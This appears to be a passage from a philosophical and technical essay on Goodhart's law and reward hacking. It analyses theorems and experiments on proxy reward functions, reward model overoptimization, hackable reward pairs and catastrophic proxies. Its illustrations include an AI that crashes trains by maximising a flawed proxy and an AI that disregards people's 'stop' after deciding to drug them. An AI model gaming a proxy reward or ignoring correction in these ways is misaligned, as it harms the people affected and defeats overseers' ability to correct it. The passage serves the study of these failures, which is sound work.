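### The scale of the error

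Because X is U minus V, the two functions must share a scale. This is easy to overlook. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve V's ordering, which requires only a ranking, but defines a "proxy gap" as V − U, which requires a shared scale. If V is always twice U, there is no misspecification, but there is a gap wherever U isn't 0.

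Rescaling V can also break the theorems' assumptions. Suppose again that V and X are independent and standard normal. The function 2V represents the same preferences as V, but the error is now U − 2V = X − V, which is not independent of V because it tends to be lower when V is higher. Someone who believes in a cardinal V can fix this by choosing the scale on which the error is independent, if there is one. The theorems therefore require V to be cardinal, but its units don't have to be fixed beforehand.

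Knowing only how a person ranks outcomes isn't enough to tell whether selecting hard on a proxy will find better options, because two functions can rank every outcome alike and have different tails. V and log V rank outcomes alike, but if log V is normally distributed, V is lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. An independent error that exceeds x with probability e^(−√x) has a tail heavier than the normal but lighter than the lognormal. If the proxy is V plus this error, selecting hard enough finds options with ever higher V. If the proxy is log V plus the same error, the error eventually dominates and the selected options are no better than average.

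The conclusion of the catastrophic Goodhart theorem can be expressed using only a ranking of the options by V. Under the theorem's conditions, the whole distribution of V among the selected options approaches its distribution in the population. A heavily optimised option would then beat a randomly chosen one only about half the time, and this holds under any relabelling of V that preserves the order. So a person with only a ranking could recognise the failure afterwards, but couldn't use the theorem to predict it, because its premises depend on the size of the errors.

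### A second model in place of V

We can replace V in the theorems with W, a second model of the same person. Then U = W + D, where D is the disagreement between the two models. In the example of the app that orders dinner, U is the plate model and W is the morning model. If D is independent of W and has a much heavier tail, the meals with the very highest plate scores will be only average according to the morning model. The proofs don't change, because they hold for any two quantities with the right distributions. This gives Steiner's Relative Goodhart a precise form.

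Nobody can observe U − V, but the app can score thousands of meals with both models on a common scale and measure how D is distributed.

We can read a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang this way. It models a recommender system and a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. Two formulas score the user's satisfaction and differ only in how strongly past content sways the user. Across the simulated recommenders, the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. But the recommender that does best on the first formula, with 61,099, scores only 986 on the second, while another recommender scores 56,539 on the second. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the second formula the goal, but the numbers would be the same if both formulas were rival models of the user and neither was the truth.

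Ordinary samples seldom include the extreme options that strong optimisation finds, so D is harder to measure for those options, where it matters most. Kwa and colleagues had the same difficulty when they measured reward models. Even their deliberate search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

A theorem about U and W also shows only that the models diverge. To call the result misbehaviour, we still need Steiner's premise that people want to stay where reasonable models of them agree.

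### Experiments with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared two models in this way, although they treated one as the truth. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This model marked the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

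They used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these curves fit the change in the gold score, R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5.

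Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

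Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with them selecting harder on the proxy always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depended on the gold score, because reward models looked light-tailed in their own tests.

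The language models in this experiment belonged to the GPT-3 family and are now very old. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. The paper's theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow only about as fast as log M, but it assumes normally distributed gold scores, so it doesn't cover heavy tails.

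The gold score doesn't always rise first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while the stipulated true reward stayed near 0, so by that standard optimisation neither helped nor did harm.

Experiments like these show that a learned proxy can diverge from the function that produced its training data, and roughly when it does. They can't show that people have such a function, because the researchers supplied the one used in the experiments. The shape of the curves also depends on the scale of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' labels recorded only which of two answers scored higher, so any order-preserving transformation of the gold score would have produced the same labels, proxies and optimised language models. But it would have changed the average gold scores, and possibly the point at which they peak.

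Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people actually intend, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann on the philosophical side of that problem. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Such tests would replace the gold model with people's judgements, but those can be mistaken too. The gold model began as a proxy for human raters, so a developer who maximised its score directly would face the same problem.

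## Checking the theorems about pairs of value functions

To report that optimisation had gone wrong, Gao and colleagues had to treat one of their two reward models as the true one. A theorem about reinforcement learning doesn't need this step, because it concerns only whether two functions can disagree.

### Hackable pairs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a system can be in. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy can leave the choice to chance. A reward function scores every action in every situation. A policy's expected reward is the total score it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. We write J_U(π) and J_V(π) for the expected reward of a policy π under the reward functions U and V.

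Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call U and V a hackable pair if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_U(π) < J_U(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises expected reward under U and lowers it under V. The example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a fixed reward for each one it cleans.

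| V (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | U (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Hackable? | Where U and V disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | U ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | U ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

The definition is symmetric. If we swap U and V, the same two policies still satisfy it, in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues introduce V as the true reward and U as the proxy, but the definition doesn't depend on these labels.

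U and V don't need a common scale either, because each inequality compares values of only one function. They do have to be cardinal, because a stochastic policy is a gamble over outcomes.

### Why almost every pair is hackable

A reward function is trivial if every policy has the same expected reward under it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way.

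The pair in the first row of the table is unhackable as long as the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. But suppose it can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. This policy has an expected reward of 0.5 under both functions. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under U and 1 under V. U therefore ranks the coin toss higher and V ranks the kitchen higher, so the pair is now hackable.

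The general proof is geometric and easier to follow with a simplified example. Suppose a robot has four hours and spends x of them in the kitchen and y in the bedroom. Each policy is a point in the triangle where x and y are at least 0 and x + y is at most 4. Let U = x and V = x + 2y.

1. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the weights are the rewards. In the example, the frequencies are the hours.
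2. Each function therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest, and it ranks policies by how far they lie in that direction. Two functions with the same direction rank all policies alike.
3. If the directions differ, some step raises one function and lowers the other. Moving an hour from the bedroom to the kitchen raises U by 1 and lowers V by 1.
4. If a policy has room around it in every direction, a small enough version of this step leads to another available policy. The pair is therefore hackable.

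The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Its proof needs only a small open set of policies, so excluding bad policies doesn't avoid the result. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy score is close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic policies.

The exception is a finite set of policies, such as the eight combinations of rooms in the table. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any such set, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. To find one, we gradually change V into −V, which reverses every preference, and stop when the ranking first changes. At that point, two policies that V ranks differently are tied, but no preference has reversed.

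*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error here. The construction fails if all the policies' frequencies lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies. A function can then only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order or tie them all.

The unhackable partner may also be of little use. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. In each of the 12, only one particular pair of policies can be tied without tying all four. A designer who hoped to leave out unimportant distinctions would therefore have almost no choice about which ones to drop.

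This theorem fits the commenter's argument against Steiner better than the results about error do, because it doesn't involve a true function. We can apply it to the plate model and the morning model of the same diner, or to every pair in a larger set of reward functions. Unless two non-trivial models rank all policies in the same order, some change of policy is an improvement under one and a loss under the other.

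### Possible disagreement and actual harm

A hackable pair need not lead to harm. The definition requires only that the functions disagree on some two policies, and training may never come near them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. That policy is enough to make the pair hackable, but nobody would find it by training a dishwashing agent, and missing it isn't the kind of failure people worry about.

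The disagreement can also be tiny. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring cases where the two policies differ by less than some ε in true reward. This would make the definition more useful but no longer symmetric, and ε would have no meaning until somebody fixed the units of V.

Comparing fewer policies is another way to bring the definition closer to capturing harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two, a reference policy and the best policy under the proxy U. If the best policy does strictly better than the reference under U, the pair of value functions is hackable exactly when the best policy does worse than the reference under V. This is proxy failure with the reference policy as the status quo. The definition still treats U and V symmetrically, but the choice of policies does not, because one of them is chosen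 only for maximising U.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that people can't safely optimise learned reward functions. They recommend training a policy on such a function in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that there is no general guarantee of safety. Validating a policy also requires a standard for judging it, which the theorem doesn't supply.

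### When the true function matters

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often optimising a proxy does harm. They rescaled U and V so that each gives the worst policy 0 and the best policy 1. They then trained policies on U with increasing optimisation pressure and measured how far V fell from its peak. The result depends on which function is U and which is V, because policies are trained on one and measured on the other.

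The experiments used small simulated environments, such as grids for an agent to cross and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, two random reward functions were blended to get proxies at various distances from the true function. V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Almost all of these pairs were presumably hackable, since two different random functions seldom rank every policy alike. If so, most hackable pairs did not lead to this kind of harm. The figure applies only to random rewards in these environments, not to real AI systems.

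Their explanation uses the same geometry as the theorem. The available policies form a solid with flat sides. If the directions of U and V are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in U's direction from a point inside the solid also raises V. Eventually the path reaches a side and has to turn to follow it in whichever direction still raises U. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from V's, V falls.

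The robot with four hours shows both possibilities. Suppose it starts with one hour in each room and is trained on U = x. It first uses its idle time for the kitchen, then takes time from the bedroom. The last two columns give two candidates for V.

| Hours (kitchen, bedroom) | U = x | V = x + 2y | V = 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the start | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1), when idle time runs out | 3 | 5 | 7 |
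| (4, 0), the highest U | 4 | 4 | 8 |

U forms a hackable pair with either candidate for V, x + 2y or 2x + y. But V falls at the end only if it is x + 2y, whose direction is about 63 degrees from U's. If V is 2x + y, whose direction is about 27 degrees from U's, it keeps rising.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. The developer must supply an angle θ and be confident that V's direction is within θ of U's. Training stops when the gain in U per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain along U's own direction. In the example, the gain is 1 per unit of distance at first and about 0.71 once the idle time runs out. If θ is 63 degrees, sin θ is about 0.89, so training stops at (3, 1). If θ is 27 degrees, sin θ is about 0.45, so training continues to (4, 0).

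The rule prevented the fall in V in all of their experiments, but it can lose reward by stopping too early. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most 63 degrees has to stop at (3, 1), even if V is really 2x + y and would have risen from 7 to 8. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may not protect V at all.

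Karwowski and colleagues write about one unknown true function, but their guarantee is that no function within θ of the proxy U falls before training stops. Someone who rejects V can therefore use the rule with a set of acceptable functions, as long as all of them lie within θ of U. The result passes the strict standard because no acceptable function ends up below the status quo. The remedy therefore doesn't need the privileged V that the measurements require, though somebody still has to decide which functions θ should cover.

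*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Swapping the two functions or rescaling V leaves the correlation unchanged, but it depends on more than V's ranking of outcomes. Suppose three equally common outcomes score 1, 3 and 0 on the proxy. If their true values are 0, 9 and 10, the correlation is about 0.10. If the true values are 0, 1 and 10, the ranking is the same but the correlation is about −0.69. A definition based on correlation therefore needs a cardinal V. It also needs to single V out if a fall in V counts as a failure and a fall in U does not.

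### Catastrophic value functions

Cross and colleagues instead ask whether a disastrous AI value function, U, could pass a similarity test. In this test, developers compare U with the human value function, V, and release the AI if the two are similar enough.

In their model, the AI starts with some probability of bringing about each state of the world. As its optimising power grows, it shifts probability towards states with higher U, until nearly all of it lies on states where U is close to its maximum. They call U catastrophic for V if the expected value of V falls to its minimum in the limit, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation. In a partial version, expected V ends up at or below some chosen level, η.

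"Catastrophic" here means only that the outcome is the worst state in the model. If the possible states were a day at the sea, a day at the lake and a day at home, optimizing a value function could lead to someone spending the day at home, and this would count as catastrophic if that person ranked home last. The word has its ordinary meaning only when the model includes a real disaster.

The paper's simplest model has finitely many states, and both U and V take values from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states on which U and V differ. If V isn't constant and no state has a V of 1, a catastrophic U can pass whenever the test allows a difference on even one state. To construct such a U, we copy V and change the value of its worst state to 1. The state people like least is then the only one with the highest U.

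Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People most want both trains to go straight on. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Trains that turn | Human value (V) | Catastrophic proxy (U) | V squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Train 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Train 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

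U agrees with V on three of the four states, but an AI that maximises U crashes the trains. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 states, so a test would have to allow fewer than one error in a million to rule out every catastrophic proxy. The test can safely allow more errors when there are perfect states, because a catastrophic U has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst state.

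Unlike hackability, this relation isn't symmetric. U is catastrophic for V, but an AI that maximised V would let both trains go straight, and that state has U's second-highest value, 0.9.

The last column of the table shows a problem with the test. Squaring V keeps the ranking of the four states, and an AI that maximised the squared function would also let both trains go straight. But squaring changes three of the four values, so this harmless function counts as three times as wrong as the one that causes a crash when we measure the share of states on which each function differs from V. Halving V also changes three values, though it leaves even preferences over gambles unchanged.

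Cross and colleagues deal with this by assuming a calibrated scale, on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best. The disagreement rate then has a definite meaning, but V must be much more than a ranking. Even a cardinal function on the four states is not enough, because people must be able to compare each state with the best and worst outcomes they can imagine.

We can easily construct a version of the theorem that uses only rankings by counting reversed pairs of states instead of changed values. If there are N states, moving the worst one to the top of the ranking reverses its comparison with each of the other N − 1. There are N(N − 1)/2 comparisons in total, so the share reversed is 2/N. That is half at the junction with two switches, but only about two in a million with 20 switches. So the conclusion that a catastrophic proxy can get a nearly perfect score doesn't depend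 on the calibrated scale.

### Continuous worlds and shared attributes

In the second model that Cross and colleagues study, states vary continuously, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. U and V are continuous, and each has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The test requires that U and V seldom differ by more than a small tolerance. Some catastrophic U can pass this test, however strict it is. The main step in the construction is to add a spike to V at its worst point, so thin that random sampling would hardly ever find it.

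The scale matters less here because the theorem also applies to the square of V, which is continuous and runs from 0 to 1, as V does. Squaring can change which proxies pass a particular test, but it doesn't change whether a catastrophic proxy can pass.

The third model again uses the features from the earlier theorem, which Cross and colleagues call attributes. V increases with every attribute, and training guarantees that U does too, but the two functions can still trade off the attributes at different rates. In one example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

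An AI of this kind always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes are bounded, a proxy can take V to η or below exactly when some state on the frontier has a V of η or less. In the example of happiness and beauty, where V was x + y, the worst states on the frontier are the two corners, with a V of about 4.25. Some proxy that gives weight to both happiness and beauty leads there, but none leads to a lower V. The lowest possible V in that example is 0, so giving weight to every attribute provides some protection. A proxy of this kind can reach the state with the lowest possible V only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

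The construction behind this theorem hardly uses V. For any state on the frontier, some function that increases with every attribute has its maximum there. Like the theorem that neglected features fall to their minimum, this is a fact about the possible states and the proxies. We need V, or a set of acceptable functions, only to say which parts of the frontier are bad.

### How likely is a catastrophic proxy?

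All these theorems show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say so, and they describe the spike in their continuous example as not particularly natural. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible U. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simpler functions a higher probability, but how simple a function is depends on the programming language used, as it did in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

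A rough calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose training gets the value of exactly one of the four railway states wrong, with each state equally likely, and assigns it a random value between 0 and 1. The AI then causes a crash only if that state is the crash state and its assigned value is above 0.9. The probability is 1/4 × 1/10, or one in 40.

Now suppose there are 20 switches, no state has a V above 0.9, and training gives random values to a random 1 per cent of the states. That is more than 10,000 errors, so the state with the highest U is almost certainly one of them. The AI in effect picks a state at random. Whether this is a disaster depends on how many of the million possible settings lead to a crash, which we can't learn from the theorem.

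### People as one another's misaligned AIs

A well-known argument that human value is fragile uses the same idea of a random state. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) reconstructs it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. The argument applies extremal Goodhart on the largest scale. On this argument, if an AI optimises a slightly wrong utility function hard enough, we should expect the result to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

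Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to any two utility functions that differ slightly, including those of two people. Some of his friends would accept futures that Yudkowsky says have lost nearly all their value, such as one that repeats a single perfect experience forever or one in which people live inside machines that simulate a good life. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

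The argument can even imply conflict between a person and their future self, since reading a book or falling in love may change what they value. Skalse and colleagues prove a precise but much weaker version. If two people's non-trivial reward functions rank even one pair of stochastic policies differently, the functions are hackable.

One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that people have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. This is true, but it doesn't establish how much similarity would be enough. People have seldom had to find out, because no one has ever been able to rearrange the whole universe to suit themselves.

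Carlsmith thinks that many other people would do far better with that much power than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips. He also finds several of the argument's premises questionable, and he doesn't conclude that people should distrust everyone else. If he is right about people, some differences between value functions do little damage even under extreme optimisation. Anyone who uses the argument against AI systems then has to explain why the differences between an AI's values and ours would do more damage.

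## Whether the impossibility grows stronger without true values

The commenter who answered Steiner in 2021 claimed more than that Goodhart's law can do without V. If people have no true values, the commenter suggested, the law's warning about AI may become even more serious. The argument took only a few sentences, and we can set it out in four steps:

1. Applied to AI, Goodhart's law is an impossibility result. Nobody can safely rely on an AI that optimises a proxy.
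2. The case for this grants the best situation a developer could hope for, in which V exists and a proxy can come close to it.
3. An impossibility that holds when we grant more still holds when we grant less.
4. So if V doesn't exist, the difficulty doesn't go away. It gets "even worse (or different at the very least)".

The words in brackets are an important hedge, because "worse" would mean that doubts about V only strengthen the case against proxies, while "different" would mean that someone has to make the case again.

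The argument's first step is too strong, because no theorem rules out every proxy. Kwa and colleagues found conditions for catastrophe, but also conditions under which harder selection on the proxy U raises the true value V without limit. A note on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that their paper grew out of, cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that bounds the gap between proxy reward and true reward under certain conditions.

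*All I know is Goodhart* describes an even simpler case. Let V = U + Δ, where U is the proxy and we don't know Δ but consider every possible Δ as likely as −Δ. Δ and −Δ cancel when we average over the possibilities, so the expected V of any policy is its U. An agent that wants to maximise expected V should then maximise the proxy. To show that this would be harmful, we need to know more about V than that the proxy contains errors.

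So the most we can say is that optimising a proxy goes badly under certain conditions, and many of those conditions concern V.

### When granting more makes a proof stronger

If a student can't finish an exam with a calculator, she can't finish it without one, because she could always have left the calculator in her bag. In general, an impossibility proof is stronger if it assumes people have help that they are free to ignore. Without that help, they have fewer methods, and the proof has already ruled out all of them.

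The reasoning fails when the assumption we grant makes the task harder. For example, a proof that nobody can hide in a room with the lights on doesn't show whether someone could hide there in the dark, because light makes hiding harder and the person hiding can't turn it off.

Some of the theorems' assumptions help the developer, and others make the task harder. Assuming that people have complete and consistent preferences helps, because it gives the developer something definite to learn. But the theorem on catastrophic Goodhart also assumes that the proxy's error has a much heavier tail than the true value V, which is unfavourable to the developer. If V doesn't exist, we lose both assumptions, so we can't carry over the theorem's conclusion as if we had removed only the helpful one.

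The commenter's third step also requires success to mean the same thing with and without V. The pass mark for the exam stays the same when the teacher confiscates the calculators, but removing V removes the standard that the theorems use to define success.

### A target and a yardstick

In these arguments, V is both a target for developers to find and an AI to maximise, and the yardstick that determines whether the result is good or bad. Having a target helps developers, but without a yardstick no result would count as a failure.

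Carlsmith quotes a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander that illustrates this, although Alexander uses it for another purpose. On the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, all the lines from Balboa Park to West Oakland follow the same route. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. The lines stand for moral systems, which agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but recommend very different things in extreme cases.

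Without V, there is no standard for judging a proxy, so "the proxy fails" is undefined. This is a problem for the commenter's argument that removing V makes proxy failure more certain. A passenger who wants to go to Richmond makes a mistake by staying on the Green Line, but if she had no destination, no train could be the wrong one. It would be strange to say that she was then even more certain to end up in the wrong place.

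The two lines end far apart whether or not anyone has a destination, just as neglected features fall to their minimum whatever V is. But to call either result a failure, we need another standard to replace V, and whether the difficulty grows depends on which standard we choose.

### Three outcomes and two standards

Neither Steiner nor the commenter tried the argument on an example, so the following test isn't theirs. It uses the town whose acceptable functions V1, V2 and V3 favour incomes, the countryside and the old neighbourhoods. Suppose the AI can bring about only b, c or d, or leave everything as it is.

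Leaving the town alone would meet both the strict and the lenient standard, so we count only an improvement on the status quo as success.

| Outcome | V1 | V2 | V3 | Better by all three (strict) | Better by at least one (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| b: factories | 10 | 2 | 7 | No | Yes |
| c: poisoned water | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| d: housing and a park | 8 | 8 | 3 | No | Yes |

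If V1 were the true utility function, b and d would both be successes. Under V2, d would be a success, and under V3, b would be. The AI could therefore improve the town under any one of these functions. But no outcome is an improvement under all three, so strict success is impossible, although both b and d achieve lenient success.

Under ordinary uncertainty about V, someone who thinks that one of the three functions is the true one, and that each is equally likely, has a two in three chance of success with either b or d. If none of them is the true one, the chance of success with either drops to zero under the strict standard and rises to certainty under the lenient one. Only the standard for success has changed, since the outcomes and the numbers are the same.

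In general, an outcome succeeds strictly only if it succeeds under every acceptable function, so proving that success is impossible under one of them rules out strict success. Lenient success requires success under only one function, so ruling it out requires proving that success is impossible under all of them.

The commenter is therefore right about developers who promise that no reasonable person will find the result worse. If developers promise only that some reasonable view will favour the result, having no single V makes that promise easier to keep. Under either promise, c is a failure whichever function we use.

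Steiner found the loss of V encouraging. In *Goodhart*, he writes that developers no longer have to hit the vanishingly small target of people's true values and can aim for a "fuzzy blob of values" instead. Like the lenient standard, this allows many acceptable outcomes, but he wouldn't accept the factories merely because V1 and V3 favour them, since he also cares how an AI settles such disagreements.

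Some of the problems on Steiner's list differ from those facing someone looking for V. They include how simple an AI's initial state can be if it is still to learn that humans are what it should learn about, and how people's wishes about being modelled should change the way it learns. Another is whether the AI should plan using its own concepts or the ones in which it describes people's values. Steiner thinks these problems are really hard but not impossible. If he is right, the hedge in the commenter's conclusion was the accurate part.

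### A set version of the hackability theorem

For one theorem, we can work out exactly what happens when several functions replace V. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two non-trivial reward functions avoid being a hackable pair only if they rank all policies alike. The following consequence isn't in their paper, but it takes only a few lines to derive:

*If two non-trivial acceptable reward functions rank policies differently, every non-trivial proxy forms a hackable pair with at least one of them.*

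1. Call the acceptable functions V1 and V2 and the proxy U, and suppose that U forms a hackable pair with neither.
2. By the original theorem, U then ranks all policies as V1 does, and also as V2 does.
3. So V1 and V2 rank all policies alike, which contradicts what we assumed.

A trivial proxy can't form a hackable pair with anything, but an AI gains nothing by optimising one.

With a single V, the only ranking of policies safe from hacking is V's own, though finding it may be hopeless in practice. With two acceptable functions that disagree, no ranking is safe. With ten that all disagree with one another, a proxy can match at most one and forms a hackable pair with at least nine. This is the best evidence for the word "worse" in the commenter's conclusion.

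The set version also rules out one response to the original theorem, which is to encode a person's broad values in the reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to one for those broad values. They take this to suggest that reward functions must encode broad values or risk hacking, and they think encoding them may be intractable. If several readings of those values are acceptable, even a reward function that encodes one of them perfectly will be hackable with respect to another. Skalse and colleagues also mention alternatives that don't simply maximise a reward, such as imitating people or limiting how hard the system optimises, and the set version doesn't count against these.

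The result reverses under a lenient definition of hacking, which counts a change of policy only if it raises U and lowers every acceptable function. V1 and V2 are then both safe proxies, because a change that raises either one can't lower every acceptable function. Any sum of the two with positive weights is also safe, since it can't rise while both V1 and V2 fall. This definition usually allows many safe rankings instead of one.

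Even the strict version doesn't show that anything will go wrong. Suppose the robot has four hours to divide between the kitchen (x) and the bedroom (y), and the acceptable functions are V1 = x + 2y and V2 = 2x + y. The proxy U = x + y weights the rooms equally. Switching from two hours in only the bedroom to three in only the kitchen raises U from 2 to 3 but lowers V1 from 4 to 3. Switching from two hours in only the kitchen to three in only the bedroom raises U by the same amount but lowers V2 from 4 to 3. So the compromise U is hackable with both functions, while V1 used as a proxy would be hackable only with V2.

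Yet the compromise does no harm, so it passes the strict standard. If the robot starts with one hour in each room, V1 and V2 are both 3. Maximising U makes it work all four hours, and however it divides them, neither function ends below 4.

The set version also depends on letting the robot choose at random. Suppose a robot picks, without randomizing, which of three rooms to clean. V1 gives 1, 1.5 and 2 for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and V2 gives 2, 1.5 and 1, so they disagree about whether the attic or the kitchen matters more. A proxy that counts clean rooms is still unhackable with both, because under either function any two rooms are worth more than any one, and all three are worth more than any two. The proxy avoids the disagreement by treating single rooms as tied, which no longer works once the robot can choose at random.

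### A dilemma for the plan to find true values

The commenter's argument becomes much better if we direct it at a particular plan, which is to find people's true values and build an AI that maximises them. The plan then faces a dilemma:

- If V exists, the AI will in practice maximise a proxy for it, which fails under the conditions of the theorems.
- If V doesn't exist, there is nothing for the plan to find or for the AI to maximise.

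So the commenter was partly right: we can see that the plan has a problem without deciding whether V exists. A developer can't dismiss the theorems just by denying that people have true values.

Neth describes a related dilemma that arises even if V exists. Broad utility functions cover many features of the world and could plausibly capture what people value, but nobody can write them down. Narrow ones, such as money, are easy to write down but subject to proxy failure. Neth compares this to an old debate about induction. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel had developed formal systems of inductive reasoning, and Nelson Goodman objected that nobody could apply them without first deciding which predicates to treat as basic. Similarly, nobody can apply the mathematics of optimisation without first discovering the correct value function, which is impossible if V doesn't exist.

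Someone who believes in V might try to avoid this problem by having the AI treat its utility function, U, as an uncertain estimate of V. *Goodhart's Curse*, which takes its title from Yudkowsky's term for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, considers this approach. Developers would need a formal definition of what U estimates, which the article calls T. Suppose T defines people's values by some fact about their brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is cautious and listens when people tell it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and learns that, by the definition it was given, the best thing to do is feed people heroin. After that, it learns nothing new about T when people shout "stop!"

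The AI in this story makes no mistake about T. It stops being cautious because it has learnt everything the definition required. Someone who rejects V can accept the heroin story too, because on nearly every reasonable reading of what people want, a permanently drugged population would be worse than the status quo.

We can also escape the other half of the dilemma by choosing a utility function instead of finding one. In the comments on *Goodhart*, Steiner credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that human preferences are underdefined but we can just pick something that seems good to us. A reader adds that Armstrong seems to think the end result has to be a utility function, because utility maximisers, unlike other systems, are stable when they reflect on themselves.

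This plan is coherent, but it isn't a plan to find true values. Its supporters therefore have to explain why their function is a better choice than the other acceptable ones, rather than claim that it is correct, even though pursuing it may lower some of the others. Steiner similarly challenges anyone still looking for true values to state how their favourite procedure models people, explain why that way is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives.

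The dilemma shows that the plan to "find the true values and maximise them" can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't prove that an AI built by people who tried to follow the plan would cause a catastrophe. If V exists, the theorems imply failure only when their conditions hold, and some imply only that the result will be less than the best possible.

If V doesn't exist, we learn even less about the outcome. An AI trained by people who wrongly believed in V would still have some utility function or other tendencies, and these might lead to the town's bus service or to the poisoned water supply. To find out which, we would need to know about the AI and the town. The dilemma is also no argument against a system that follows instructions or limits its optimisation.

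### Whether Goodhart problems are robust

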